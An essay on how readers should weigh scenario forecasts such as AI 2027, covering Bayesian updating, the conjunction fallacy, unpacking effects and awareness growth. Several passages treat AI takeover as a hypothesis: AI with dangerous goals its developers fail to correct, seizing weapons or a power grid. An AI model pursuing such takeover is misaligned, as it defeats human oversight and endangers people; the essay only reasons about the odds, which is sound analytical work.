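Historians who tell rival stories can still move closer to agreement, because both must account for documents that neither of them wrote. Suppose one historian is 80% sure that the nobles in Prague were planning a war, and another thinks the probability is 20%. Then an archivist finds a letter from the week before, in which one of the nobles hires soldiers for two years. Both historians agree that such a letter is ten times as likely if the nobles were planning a war. By Bayes' rule, the first should now be 98% sure and the second 71%. The gap between them has shrunk from 60 points to about 26, although neither has adopted the other's worldview.

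Such a record is not neutral. Officials burn letters, victors keep the archives, and a historian may suspect that a document they dislike is forged. But neither of the two historians could invent a letter to support their story, and papers they have yet to read may contradict either account.

A story about the future has no record of the events it describes. "Footprints exist after, not before the event they testify to," Danto wrote. Van den Akker uses Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History* as an example. When the book came out in 1965, a reader might have had good reasons to predict that it would become a classic. The new edition of 1985 is a different kind of evidence that it did, which nobody could have had in 1965. A reader of *AI 2027* can likewise have reasons to expect an AI takeover, but can't have traces of one.

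A narrative sentence about the past, such as the claim that a war began in Prague, is true because people went on to fight the war. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's decision to keep racing China begins the catastrophe, but only because Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote the catastrophe. In the other ending, the company slows down and humanity survives, so the same earlier months lead up to a narrow escape. Historians could put the death of White's king at the beginning of one story and the end of another, but they would have archives about what his death led to, while readers of *AI 2027* have only the two endings.

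Hempel's demand for generalizations is also much harder to avoid in a forecast. To explain the migration from the Dust Bowl, a historian doesn't have to show that it was probable, because we know the families went to California, and some of them said why. Carroll's necessary conditions are enough to connect the steps in that history, but not in a forecast, because an event can be necessary for a disaster and still be very unlikely to lead to one. Scenario writers have to give some reason to think that each step would probably follow from the one before, which means relying on generalizations about how companies, governments and machines behave. Ruth, who gives a takeover 30%, and Karl, who gives it 1%, disagree about those generalizations, among other things, even before they consider how each added detail affects the probability of the whole story.

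History can still help them with the generalizations. Archives contain evidence of how fast countries have built factories in wartime and how often governments have ignored warnings about weapons they wanted. That evidence can constrain both Ruth and Karl, as the letter constrained the two historians. But they would still have to agree on which past cases resemble a superintelligence, which they can't settle from archives.

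The experiments suggest two precautions for readers of scenarios, though nobody appears to have tested either on stories about AI. Even false endings changed how people saw the earlier facts, so a reader could estimate the chance of a takeover at several points before reaching the end. Fischhoff's participants believed that their ending had happened, so a reader who knows that *AI 2027* is a forecast may be less affected. The trial experiment also suggests that comparing a vivid scenario with a list of objections puts the objections at an unfair disadvantage. Karl could instead write a month-by-month account of how a takeover attempt fails, and he and Ruth could compare the steps of the two stories.

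As the dates in a scenario arrive, Ruth and Karl can start to check its early chapters against a record that neither of them wrote. The extinction itself is different, because a record that proved Ruth right about it would come too late for either of them to use.

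## How a detailed story raises estimates of probability

Until the dates in a scenario arrive, readers have to estimate how probable its events are. Detail makes this harder, because each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story but can make it more believable. Readers who know this sometimes make the opposite mistake of concluding that an event is almost impossible because one detailed story about it is almost certainly false.

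### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true. It can't be more probable than any of its parts, as two lines prove:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B)

P(A and not-B) ≥ 0, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If it rains tomorrow, it will rain either with thunder or without it, so the chance of rain is the chance of rain with thunder plus the chance of rain without thunder. The second chance can't be below zero, so rain with thunder can't be more probable than rain.

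The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed description more probable than a less detailed one that it entails. The best-known example is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% said it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

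Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed this to "representativeness", meaning that people judge how probable a description is by how well it matches Linda. Adding feminism to the description improves the match. Tversky and Kahneman then tried to get people to notice the mistake.

| Task | People | Preferred the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
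| Rate the probability of each statement | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate them, after taking several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

A plausible cause can raise estimates of probability, just as a good match can. In another problem, the police are investigating Mr. P., a mild-mannered businessman who was once convicted of smuggling. Some students ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee, and others the possibility that he had done so to stop the employee from talking to the police. Only 23% of the students given no motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of those given the motive.

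Professional forecasters made a similar error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

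Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the first group had not seen the other version of the question, so nobody in it could have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. But because the groups were separate, no forecaster contradicted himself. Perhaps the second group was right to give a higher figure, because the question reminded them of a way relations could collapse that the first group had overlooked. The averages are inconsistent either way, but the experiment can't show which one was further from the truth.

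### What people mean by "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that most people who give the usual answer about Linda take "probable" to mean plausible or believable, as it can in everyday speech. Someone applying the conjunction rule doesn't need the description of Linda, but people expect a speaker to tell them things for a reason, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description useful.

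To test this, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain the word to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The rest were words such as "possibility" and "conceivability". Fifteen of the students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

In their next experiment, some students first said how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a way to use the description. Violations of the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students thinking aloud. Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and none broke the rule.

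Misunderstanding can't easily explain some of Tversky and Kahneman's other results. They asked students to bet on which sequence of colors would appear in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for a real $25, 65% chose the longer sequence, and the question never mentioned probability. In a study of physicians, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom as less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one. Nearly all said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms.

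Misunderstanding therefore probably explains much of the Linda result, but not the whole fallacy. Both teams found that people do better when they count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group.

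The different meanings of "probable" also complicate discussions of scenarios. A reader who calls the events of *AI 2027* 70% likely may mean that they fit together well. Asking her how many of 100 possible futures would include those events makes it easier to tell whether she means that.

### Imagining and explaining an event

Picturing an event can be enough to affect a reader's estimate of its probability, even if she doesn't compare two descriptions. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a leading college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict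 an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups predicted similar season records. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference.

Imagination may affect behavior too. According to *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012), Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. But unlike an election result, subscribing was the homeowners' own decision, so imagining the service may simply have made them want it.

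The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. The title of Sherman and colleagues' chapter indicates that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to imagine. *AI 2027* could therefore raise Ruth's estimate of the chance of a takeover, because she finds one easy to picture, and lower Karl's, because he struggles to picture one, without giving either of them any information.

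The psychologist Derek Koehler gave a different explanation in his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To imagine or explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and consider how well it fits what they know. This changes how they see the problem and what evidence they look for, so they give too little weight to the alternatives. If Koehler is right, rereading a scenario to check whether it makes sense may increase a reader's confidence in it.

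Imagining an event repeatedly seems to raise its plausibility most when the event is emotional. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) had 30 students imagine meeting people they knew in familiar places. They imagined some events once on the day of the test and others four times, then rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5. Unpleasant events averaged 2.27 after one attempt and 2.77 after four, and pleasant events averaged 2.47 and 2.81. The difference for neutral events was not statistically significant. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest rise in emotional arousal (a correlation of 0.59), though the small sample makes that figure very uncertain.

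The effect doesn't always appear. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, tested 187 students. Some of them repeatedly imagined achieving their own goals, but this did not make them think they were more likely to succeed. They had probably pictured graduating or finding a job many times already, so doing it a few more times added little. For the same reason, a takeover story may have less effect on someone who has thought about the subject for years.

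### Breaking a possibility into cases

Tversky and Koehler combined several of these findings in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the second description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler called this kind of listing "unpacking". In their model, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging:

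judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for its alternative)

Suppose a reader assigns support of 1 to an AI takeover and 9 to no takeover, so she judges a takeover 10% likely. If someone unpacks the takeover into biological weapons, robot armies, gradual dependence on AI and any other means, and her support for it doubles to 2, her estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If someone instead unpacks the alternative into slow progress, successful safety work, government bans and failed takeover attempts, and her support for it doubles to 18, her estimate falls to 1/19, or 5%. After she has seen both lists, her estimate is 2/20, which is 10% again.

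Real readers won't respond this neatly, but the example shows why an author who describes five ways to lose control of AI and no ways to keep it can raise readers' estimates of that risk without presenting any evidence. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls the unpacking effect robust and reports that unpacking also increased people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people give to separate cases sometimes add up to less than the probability they give to the whole.

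### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky made a broader case against relying on stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He didn't think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But they would object that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case from another planet.

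Yudkowsky argues in part that writers choose events to entertain. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observes that films seldom show humanity suddenly going extinct, though this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. Yudkowsky thinks a story corrected for this bias would still not be a forecast, because a novelist has to choose one outcome instead of dividing probability among many, as a forecaster can. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boarding an alien ship has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% probability of carrying an iron crowbar.

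He also objects to starting a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, because this singles out one very specific future without first establishing why it deserves attention. He measures the evidence needed in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, it would take 98 bits to bring one of them to odds of about 1 to 4 and only two more to make it as likely as not, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the possibility worth discussing.

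Yudkowsky accepts that a story can sometimes be evidence. He once caught himself defending a view about brain implants by citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had lost most of his hardware. The character's injuries were fictional, but Yudkowsky allows that Vinge's choice to write them deserves some weight as a possible sign of what Vinge expected.

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agrees that most fiction is "dangerous to learn from". In an interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he said that his team chose events because they seemed likely, and that Scott Alexander made the text entertaining afterwards. That answers the objection about entertainment, but not the one about choosing a single outcome. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, although Kokotajlo said his team wasn't confident that Vance would even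 run.

### Multiplying the steps of a story

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who regards *AI 2027* as fiction, attacked its darker ending with arithmetic in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025). He supposed that the ending required eight things to happen and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. He didn't list the eight, but the steps he doubted included reliable AI agents, particular political decisions and people giving up without a fight. "For simplicity" he treated them as independent, meaning that none of them makes any other more or less likely, and multiplied:

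0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 4 in 100 billion

He concluded that the chance of this ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero", and that an asteroid was far more likely to hit him.

Marcus is right that a chain of doubtful steps is much less probable than any one of them. But multiplying their separate probabilities is correct only if the steps really are independent. The general rule uses the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

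P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₈) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₈ given A₁ to A₇)

The steps of *AI 2027* depend heavily on one another. An AI that is excellent at research makes a better AI more likely, and a government that has seen what the better AI can do has more reason to want it in its military. If a single cause determined whether all eight steps happened or none did, and each step had a 5% chance, the chance of all eight would also be 5%. That is more than a billion times Marcus's result, which uses the same estimate for each step.

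The table shows how much the answer depends on the conditional probabilities.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |

None of this shows that 80% is a better figure than 5%. But the calculation is useful even to someone who would choose 80%, because it shows that the whole story probably won't happen even when each step seems likely. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments in which people generally overestimated the probability of such combinations. So Marcus was right to multiply, but he needed the probability of each step given that the earlier steps had happened.

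His result also concerns a story with dates. Marcus wrote that if any one step came late, the whole timeline would move back. A takeover in 2045 would therefore make *AI 2027* wrong about the timing but not about the danger. Marcus said he couldn't promise that AI as capable as humans was more than ten years away.

### Details the conclusion does not need

Suppose the story contains ten details that its conclusion doesn't need, such as who wins the 2028 election, and each has a 50% chance given everything else in the story. Together they make the story 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less likely. If a takeover of the kind described has a 10% chance, this exact version has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The takeover's chance is still 10%, because it could also happen with any of the other 1,023 combinations of details.

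Kokotajlo made a similar point when Sun asked him about stacking probabilities. He agreed that each added claim makes a scenario less likely, and said the chance of "literally this scenario" was extremely small. He called it one branch in a tree of possible futures, but expected it to share many broad similarities with what actually happens. His math is correct, but "broad similarities" could mean almost anything. A reader can test the claim only if he specifies which parts of the story he would drop and which he would defend.

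### One event, many stories

An event that can come about in many ways may be probable even if each way is not. If no two of the stories can both be true, and together they cover every possible takeover, then:

P(takeover) = P(story 1) + P(story 2) + P(story 3) + …

A hundred thousand different stories in which humans lose control, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would add up to 10%. Anyone who wrote a story in which humans stay in control, in as much detail as *AI 2027*, and multiplied the probabilities of its steps as Marcus did would also get a number close to zero. One of these two outcomes has to happen, so we can't infer much about the probability of either from the tiny probability of one detailed story.

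People seem to be as poor at adding up the chances of different routes to an outcome as they are at multiplying the chances of successive steps. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge a plan by imagining scenarios will tend to favor success, which follows one chain of likely steps, over failure, which can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. If a plan has 20 parts and each has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This helps Karl's case, since an AI's plan to take over could also fail in many ways.

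Listing the ways an outcome could happen, with a probability beside each, can make the total probability seem too small. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes 13 experiments on this by Karmarkar and Kupor (2023). For example, people told that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection think the infection is less likely if they also learn that one kind of flea accounts for 10%, another for 8% and so on. Ingendahl and colleagues tested whether people were misreading the numbers. Unpacking a danger in words tends to raise estimates, so a writer who adds small percentages to the same list may lower them instead.

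Ruth might reply to Karl that AI systems will have many opportunities and need to succeed only once. If they make five independent attempts, each with a 17% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 61%. But if all five attempts depend on whether governments trust AI too much, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as low as 17%. Ruth's answer could therefore be too high because it assumes independence, the same assumption that made Marcus's answer too low.

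### Estimating the event instead of the story

A reader can avoid both errors by estimating the probability of only what the conclusion requires. To work out what that is, she can ask of each claim in the story whether the ending could still happen without it. In *AI 2027*, she can drop the election. The AI needs some way to overpower people, so she can't simply drop the biological weapons, but she can replace them with "some means of taking control". She can also drop the dates, unless the question is about a particular year.

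She then estimates each remaining claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. It may help to ask in how many of 100 such futures the next claim would also hold. Finally, she adds the chance of reaching the same event by routes that don't need all of these claims. Ruth and Karl, who give a takeover this century 30% and 1%, might fill in the table like this:

| Claim, assuming the ones above it | Ruth | Karl |
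|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that can outplan people in most fields | 90% | 60% |
| Some of it has dangerous goals that its developers fail to correct | 60% | 20% |
| It gains access to enough factories, robots or weapons | 70% | 25% |
| It takes control before people can stop it | 70% | 20% |
| All four claims | 26% | 0.6% |
| Other routes to a takeover | 4% | 0.4% |
| Total | 30% | 1% |

Ruth and Karl can now see that they are closest on whether companies will build such an AI, and that a different election result would not change any of these numbers. Their estimates differ by the largest ratio on whether people could stop the AI once it had the means to take control, so that is a good place to look for evidence.

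The number of rows can distort the result. Many people hesitate to go above 80%, and four rows at 80% multiply to 41%, while eight multiply to 17%. A reader who splits the same argument into more rows may get a lower answer without having learned anything. She can check by combining two rows and estimating them together. If the total changes, at least one of her estimates was wrong.

The row for other routes is the hardest to fill in, because it includes routes that neither of them has thought of. It makes up two fifths of Karl's total, so doubling it would raise his estimate from 1% to 1.4% even if he still rejected every step of *AI 2027*.

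## How a story can reveal a possibility the reader had not considered

A story can describe a route to an AI takeover that neither Ruth nor Karl had thought of, even if none of its events has happened. Awareness growth means considering, for the first time, a possibility that one's earlier probabilities did not cover or did not distinguish from others. An invented story can lead a reader to do this without the reader trusting its author about anything. But almost any gripping story can feel like a discovery, so we need to know when a discovery justifies a higher probability estimate.

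### Why Bayes' rule cannot add a possibility

A reader who follows Bayes' rule multiplies her old odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio. If she has never considered the hypothesis, she has no old odds to multiply. Treating them as zero doesn't help, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes Bayesian learning as a process in which the universe shrinks. A person starts with a fixed list of possibilities, and evidence rules some of them out. But people also discover possibilities that were missing from the list. Before he sailed, Columbus could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a continent he had never heard of.

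In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a list of possibilities can grow. Suppose your local cinema is showing a foreign film tonight, and you think it must be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If you realize the language could be easy or difficult to follow, you refine the list by splitting each possibility in two. If you realize the film could be a drama, you expand the list to include a possibility it had left out.

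### Keeping the old ratios fixed

Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for such discoveries, called reverse Bayesianism. A new possibility should take its probability from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same. If P stands for probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ for probabilities afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

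A detective with three suspects illustrates the name "reverse Bayesianism". When she clears the gardener, she uses Bayes' rule to divide his probability between the butler and the cook in proportion to what they already had. When she discovers a suspect she had overlooked, she does the reverse, taking probability from the existing suspects in proportion to what they had. The new suspect's existence alone gives her no reason to change how likely she thinks the butler is relative to the cook.

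Clara, another hypothetical reader, thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI will turn out to be safe and a 10% chance that people will misuse it and cause a disaster. She then reads a story in which AI systems take power for themselves, which had never occurred to her, and gives this new kind of disaster 5%. That leaves 95% for the old possibilities:

safe: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

misuse: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

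any disaster: 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145

Safety is still nine times as likely as misuse, but the total chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 14.5%. Reverse Bayesianism provides no way to calculate the 5%, so Clara has to estimate it herself. The story's details may lead her to overestimate it, as in the conjunction fallacy.

### When the ratios should change

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) presents two examples that challenge the rule. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you give this person a 20% chance of being the singer, Bob and the landlord drop to 40% each. The chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%, which seems reasonable.

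In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge a 20% chance, the lion should drop to 30%, because the coin is fair and tails should stay at 50%. But if you keep the ratio between heads and the lion fixed, both drop to 40%, and the chance of tails rises to 60%.

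The old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities were the same in both examples, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism will give the right answer in both. You can't keep every ratio fixed either, because if the landlord had to remain as probable as "Bob" and also as probable as "a tenant", the other tenant would get a probability of zero.

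Clara treats the new disaster like the other tenant. That is right if she reached her 10% by thinking about criminals and governments misusing AI. But she may have started from a belief that powerful new technologies lead to disaster about 10% of the time, and assumed that misuse was the only way it could happen. Her 10% would then be like the 50% for tails, and the story should make her divide it into 5% for misuse and 5% for AI taking power, without raising the total.

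Becoming aware of a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Someone else then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to another old possibility, that they are just good friends. Similarly, you might realize that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

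A defender of reverse Bayesianism could reply that you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller from the start, so you have only corrected sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't make the inference until you noticed that films differ in this way. The defender could also divide the change into two steps, with the ratios staying fixed when you first think of the party and changing only when you learn something further. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step is hard to justify, since nothing has happened between the two. The division is still useful for a reader like Clara, because it separates the effect of noticing a possibility from that of reasoning about it.

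Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, offers a different reply to Mahtani's examples. A person first works out which of her new possibilities correspond to her old ones, then applies a rule about ratios. This lets reverse Bayesianism handle the flat and the coin, but leaves open how people should match the possibilities. Clara would still have to decide whether her 10% was about misuse or about disaster in general. Richard Pettigrew looked for guidance in the standard arguments for how to respond to evidence. They support the same response to evidence, but he found that they support different rules for new possibilities.

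### A reader who had already left room

Omar reads the same story as Clara, but he had given 86% to safety, 10% to misuse and 4% to "some other disaster". AI taking power is a new idea to him too, but it falls under "some other disaster", so he only has to divide that 4%.

| Outcome | Clara before | Clara after | Omar before | Omar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 85.5% | 86% | 86% |
| Misuse | 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |
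| AI takes power | Not considered | 5% | Not distinguished | 3% |
| Some other disaster | Not considered | Not considered | 4% | 1% |
| Any disaster | 10% | 14.5% | 14% | 14% |

Clara and Omar both responded correctly to the story, and they ended up half a percentage point apart. If Omar had copied Clara and added a new 5%, he would have counted the same danger twice, and his total would have risen to 18.3%. An observer who saw only that the story moved Clara and not Omar might wrongly think that she was gullible or he was stubborn.

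Noticing a possibility therefore justifies raising an estimate of disaster only if the estimate did not already cover that possibility. An estimate can cover it with a separate row, as Omar's did, or through a general judgment about new technologies. Omar could still raise his total if the story also gave him evidence, such as a fact about how companies train AI that he could check.

De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that a rational person always has a row like Omar's. Someone who thinks a wrapped book might be a novel or a collection of poems must also have some degree of belief that it is neither. When she first hears of short stories, she divides "neither" into short stories and everything else. On this view, Clara had in effect assigned zero probability to her missing row, so her rise corrects an oversight.

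Critics object that there is no principled way to decide how large such a row should be, because nobody can compare an unknown theory with the evidence. De Canson replies that people can know something about possibilities they can't describe. If someone who loves experimental literature gives you a book, it may well be neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who has seen many theories fail can expect today's theories to fail without knowing what will replace them. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of "everything else" without some grasp of all the possibilities, which they lack. They accept that people may think this way but not that rationality requires it.

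De Canson's examples suggest a way to choose the size of the row. Omar could check how many of today's concerns are missing from lists of AI dangers that experts drew up ten years ago. If many are, 4% may be too low. Clara should also add a row of her own, because she has just found out that her list was incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine.

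### How a reader can tell what she had covered

Mahtani argues that people often have attitudes toward possibilities they have never consciously considered. In one version of her example, the singer shouts from the shower that he and Bob are both tenants. If this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, you are only mildly surprised. If you have often stayed there with close friends who never mentioned anyone else, you are astonished. How surprised you are suggests how likely you would have thought it was that someone else lived there, if anyone had asked.

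A reader can try the same test on a story. Clara could imagine reading in a reliable newspaper that an AI had seized control of a country's power grid against its developers' wishes. If she would have thought "I was afraid of something like this", her 10% may already have included that possibility. If the report would have baffled her, her 10% probably didn't include it.

The test is less reliable after she has read the story. Because of hindsight bias, she may feel that she had always expected such a disaster. Breaking a danger down into specific cases also tends to raise estimates of how likely it is, so even if the danger seems greater to her after reading, that doesn't show she had overlooked it before. She would do better to list possible disasters before reading, with an entry for anything else and a note on how she reached the total.

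### Why skeptics and believers will answer differently

Karl can say that a new takeover story is already covered by the 0.4% he gave to other routes, while Ruth can say that he had obviously never thought of it and should raise his total. Skeptics will tend to agree with Karl, and believers with Ruth.

If readers treat every story about a new kind of disaster as a discovery, their estimate of disaster will rise with each one they read. Suppose Clara read ten stories about ten new kinds of disaster, and each time gave the new disaster a probability of 5% and reduced her other probabilities in proportion. Her total estimate of disaster would go from 10% to 46%, without any evidence that the world was more dangerous than she had thought. Stories can also reveal safeguards. If the first story had described one she had never considered, and she had given that outcome 5%, her estimate of disaster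 would have fallen to 9.5%. Because writers find disasters more exciting than safeguards, someone who learns about AI mainly from stories will hear of many more ways for it to go wrong than ways to keep it safe.

But if Karl treats every story as already covered, no discovery can change his mind. Ruth could ask him how likely each of 20 other routes is, choosing routes that can't happen together. If he gives each one 0.1%, they add up to 2%, five times what he had set aside. He would have to lower some of these estimates or set aside more.

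Written notes can show whether Karl had thought of a particular route, but not whether a general belief already covered it. Ruth may have reached her 30% by adding up the routes she knew about, while Karl may have started from a belief that societies nearly always bring dangerous technologies under control, then filled in his table to fit. A story about a new route could then justify raising Ruth's estimate, because she is like someone who has overlooked a tenant, but not Karl's, because his 1% is more like the 50% for tails. If so, they would do better to discuss how well history supports Karl's general belief than the story.

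### Showing that something could happen

Sometimes a reader has considered an event but dismissed it because she cannot see how it could happen. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), the philosopher of history William Dray argued against Hempel that an explanation can show how such an event was possible without showing that it had to happen. He called this a "how-possibly" explanation. In his example, a radio commentator says that a baseball is about to hit high up on the fence, and then that a fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high are puzzled until they hear that the fielder climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform.

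The ladder removes the listeners' reason for thinking the catch was impossible, but does not show that it was likely. They believe it happened because the commentator said so. A reader of *AI 2027* has no such report of the events it describes. At best, the story removes her reason for thinking they are impossible.

A coherent story can therefore refute the claim "there is no way this could happen" if the reader accepts each step as possible. Someone who had given a takeover zero probability would have to raise it, but she could not tell from the story whether to raise it to one in a million or one in two. Karl already gives it 1%, so he learns nothing from a story that shows it is possible. The story might still overturn a narrower belief, such as that no government would ever let an AI control weapons, but he could go on thinking such a decision unlikely.

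### What scenario writers say they have learned

Companies have long used stories to challenge their managers' assumptions. Pierre Wack, who led the scenario planners at the oil company Shell, described their work in two 1985 articles. In the early 1970s, most of Shell's managers expected oil to remain cheap and plentiful. Before the 1973 oil crisis, his team presented them with scenarios in which oil-producing countries limited supply and prices rose sharply. The planners also wrote out what would have to happen for supply to keep up with demand, and called this the "three-miracle" scenario because it required three very unlikely things at once. Writing a story in detail can thus show that what people expect is improbable. However, Wack was describing his own team's success at one company, which is weak evidence that scenarios usually improve decisions.

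Scenario planners normally write several stories so that nobody mistakes one of them for a forecast. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an EA Forum post about existential risks from AI, recommends this approach because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's science office (GO-Science) combined six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures for testing policies, though a policy that works in all five could still fail in a future that nobody wrote. The real future could include parts of several stories, so assigning the five probabilities that add up to 100% would make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations also describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive".

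Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that he had learned things from writing scenarios. While preparing *AI 2027*, his team played war games in which people took the roles of governments and companies. In one game, the players asked their very capable AI systems to invent a reliable lie detector. The United States and China could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. The president also used the device to test his officials' loyalty, and many failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said his team had not been thinking about lie detectors until then.

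Like the surprise party, this discovery would violate reverse Bayesianism, because a reliable lie detector makes a treaty more likely relative to a continued arms race. But the game gave the players no evidence that anyone could build one. They only guessed that AI systems far more capable than today's probably could. An engineer who doubts that guess has still learned to watch for a reliable lie detector.

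Another of Kokotajlo's examples is closer to the film, because he could have reasoned his way to the answer. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario, he realized that AI companies that fall behind would have a reason to start calling for safety regulation. He already knew that companies follow their interests, but he had not applied this to the companies losing the race until he had to write what they did next.

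### Testing a plan by writing a story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asks people who propose a policy to test it by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they should ask what happens next and whether any country or company has an incentive to do something else.

The project found a gap in one of its own plans this way. It was writing a scenario about how the US government should respond to rapid AI progress, and wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development. The writers then realized that neither country could easily check whether the other had paused, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash program to develop that technology, and they also changed their real policy priorities.

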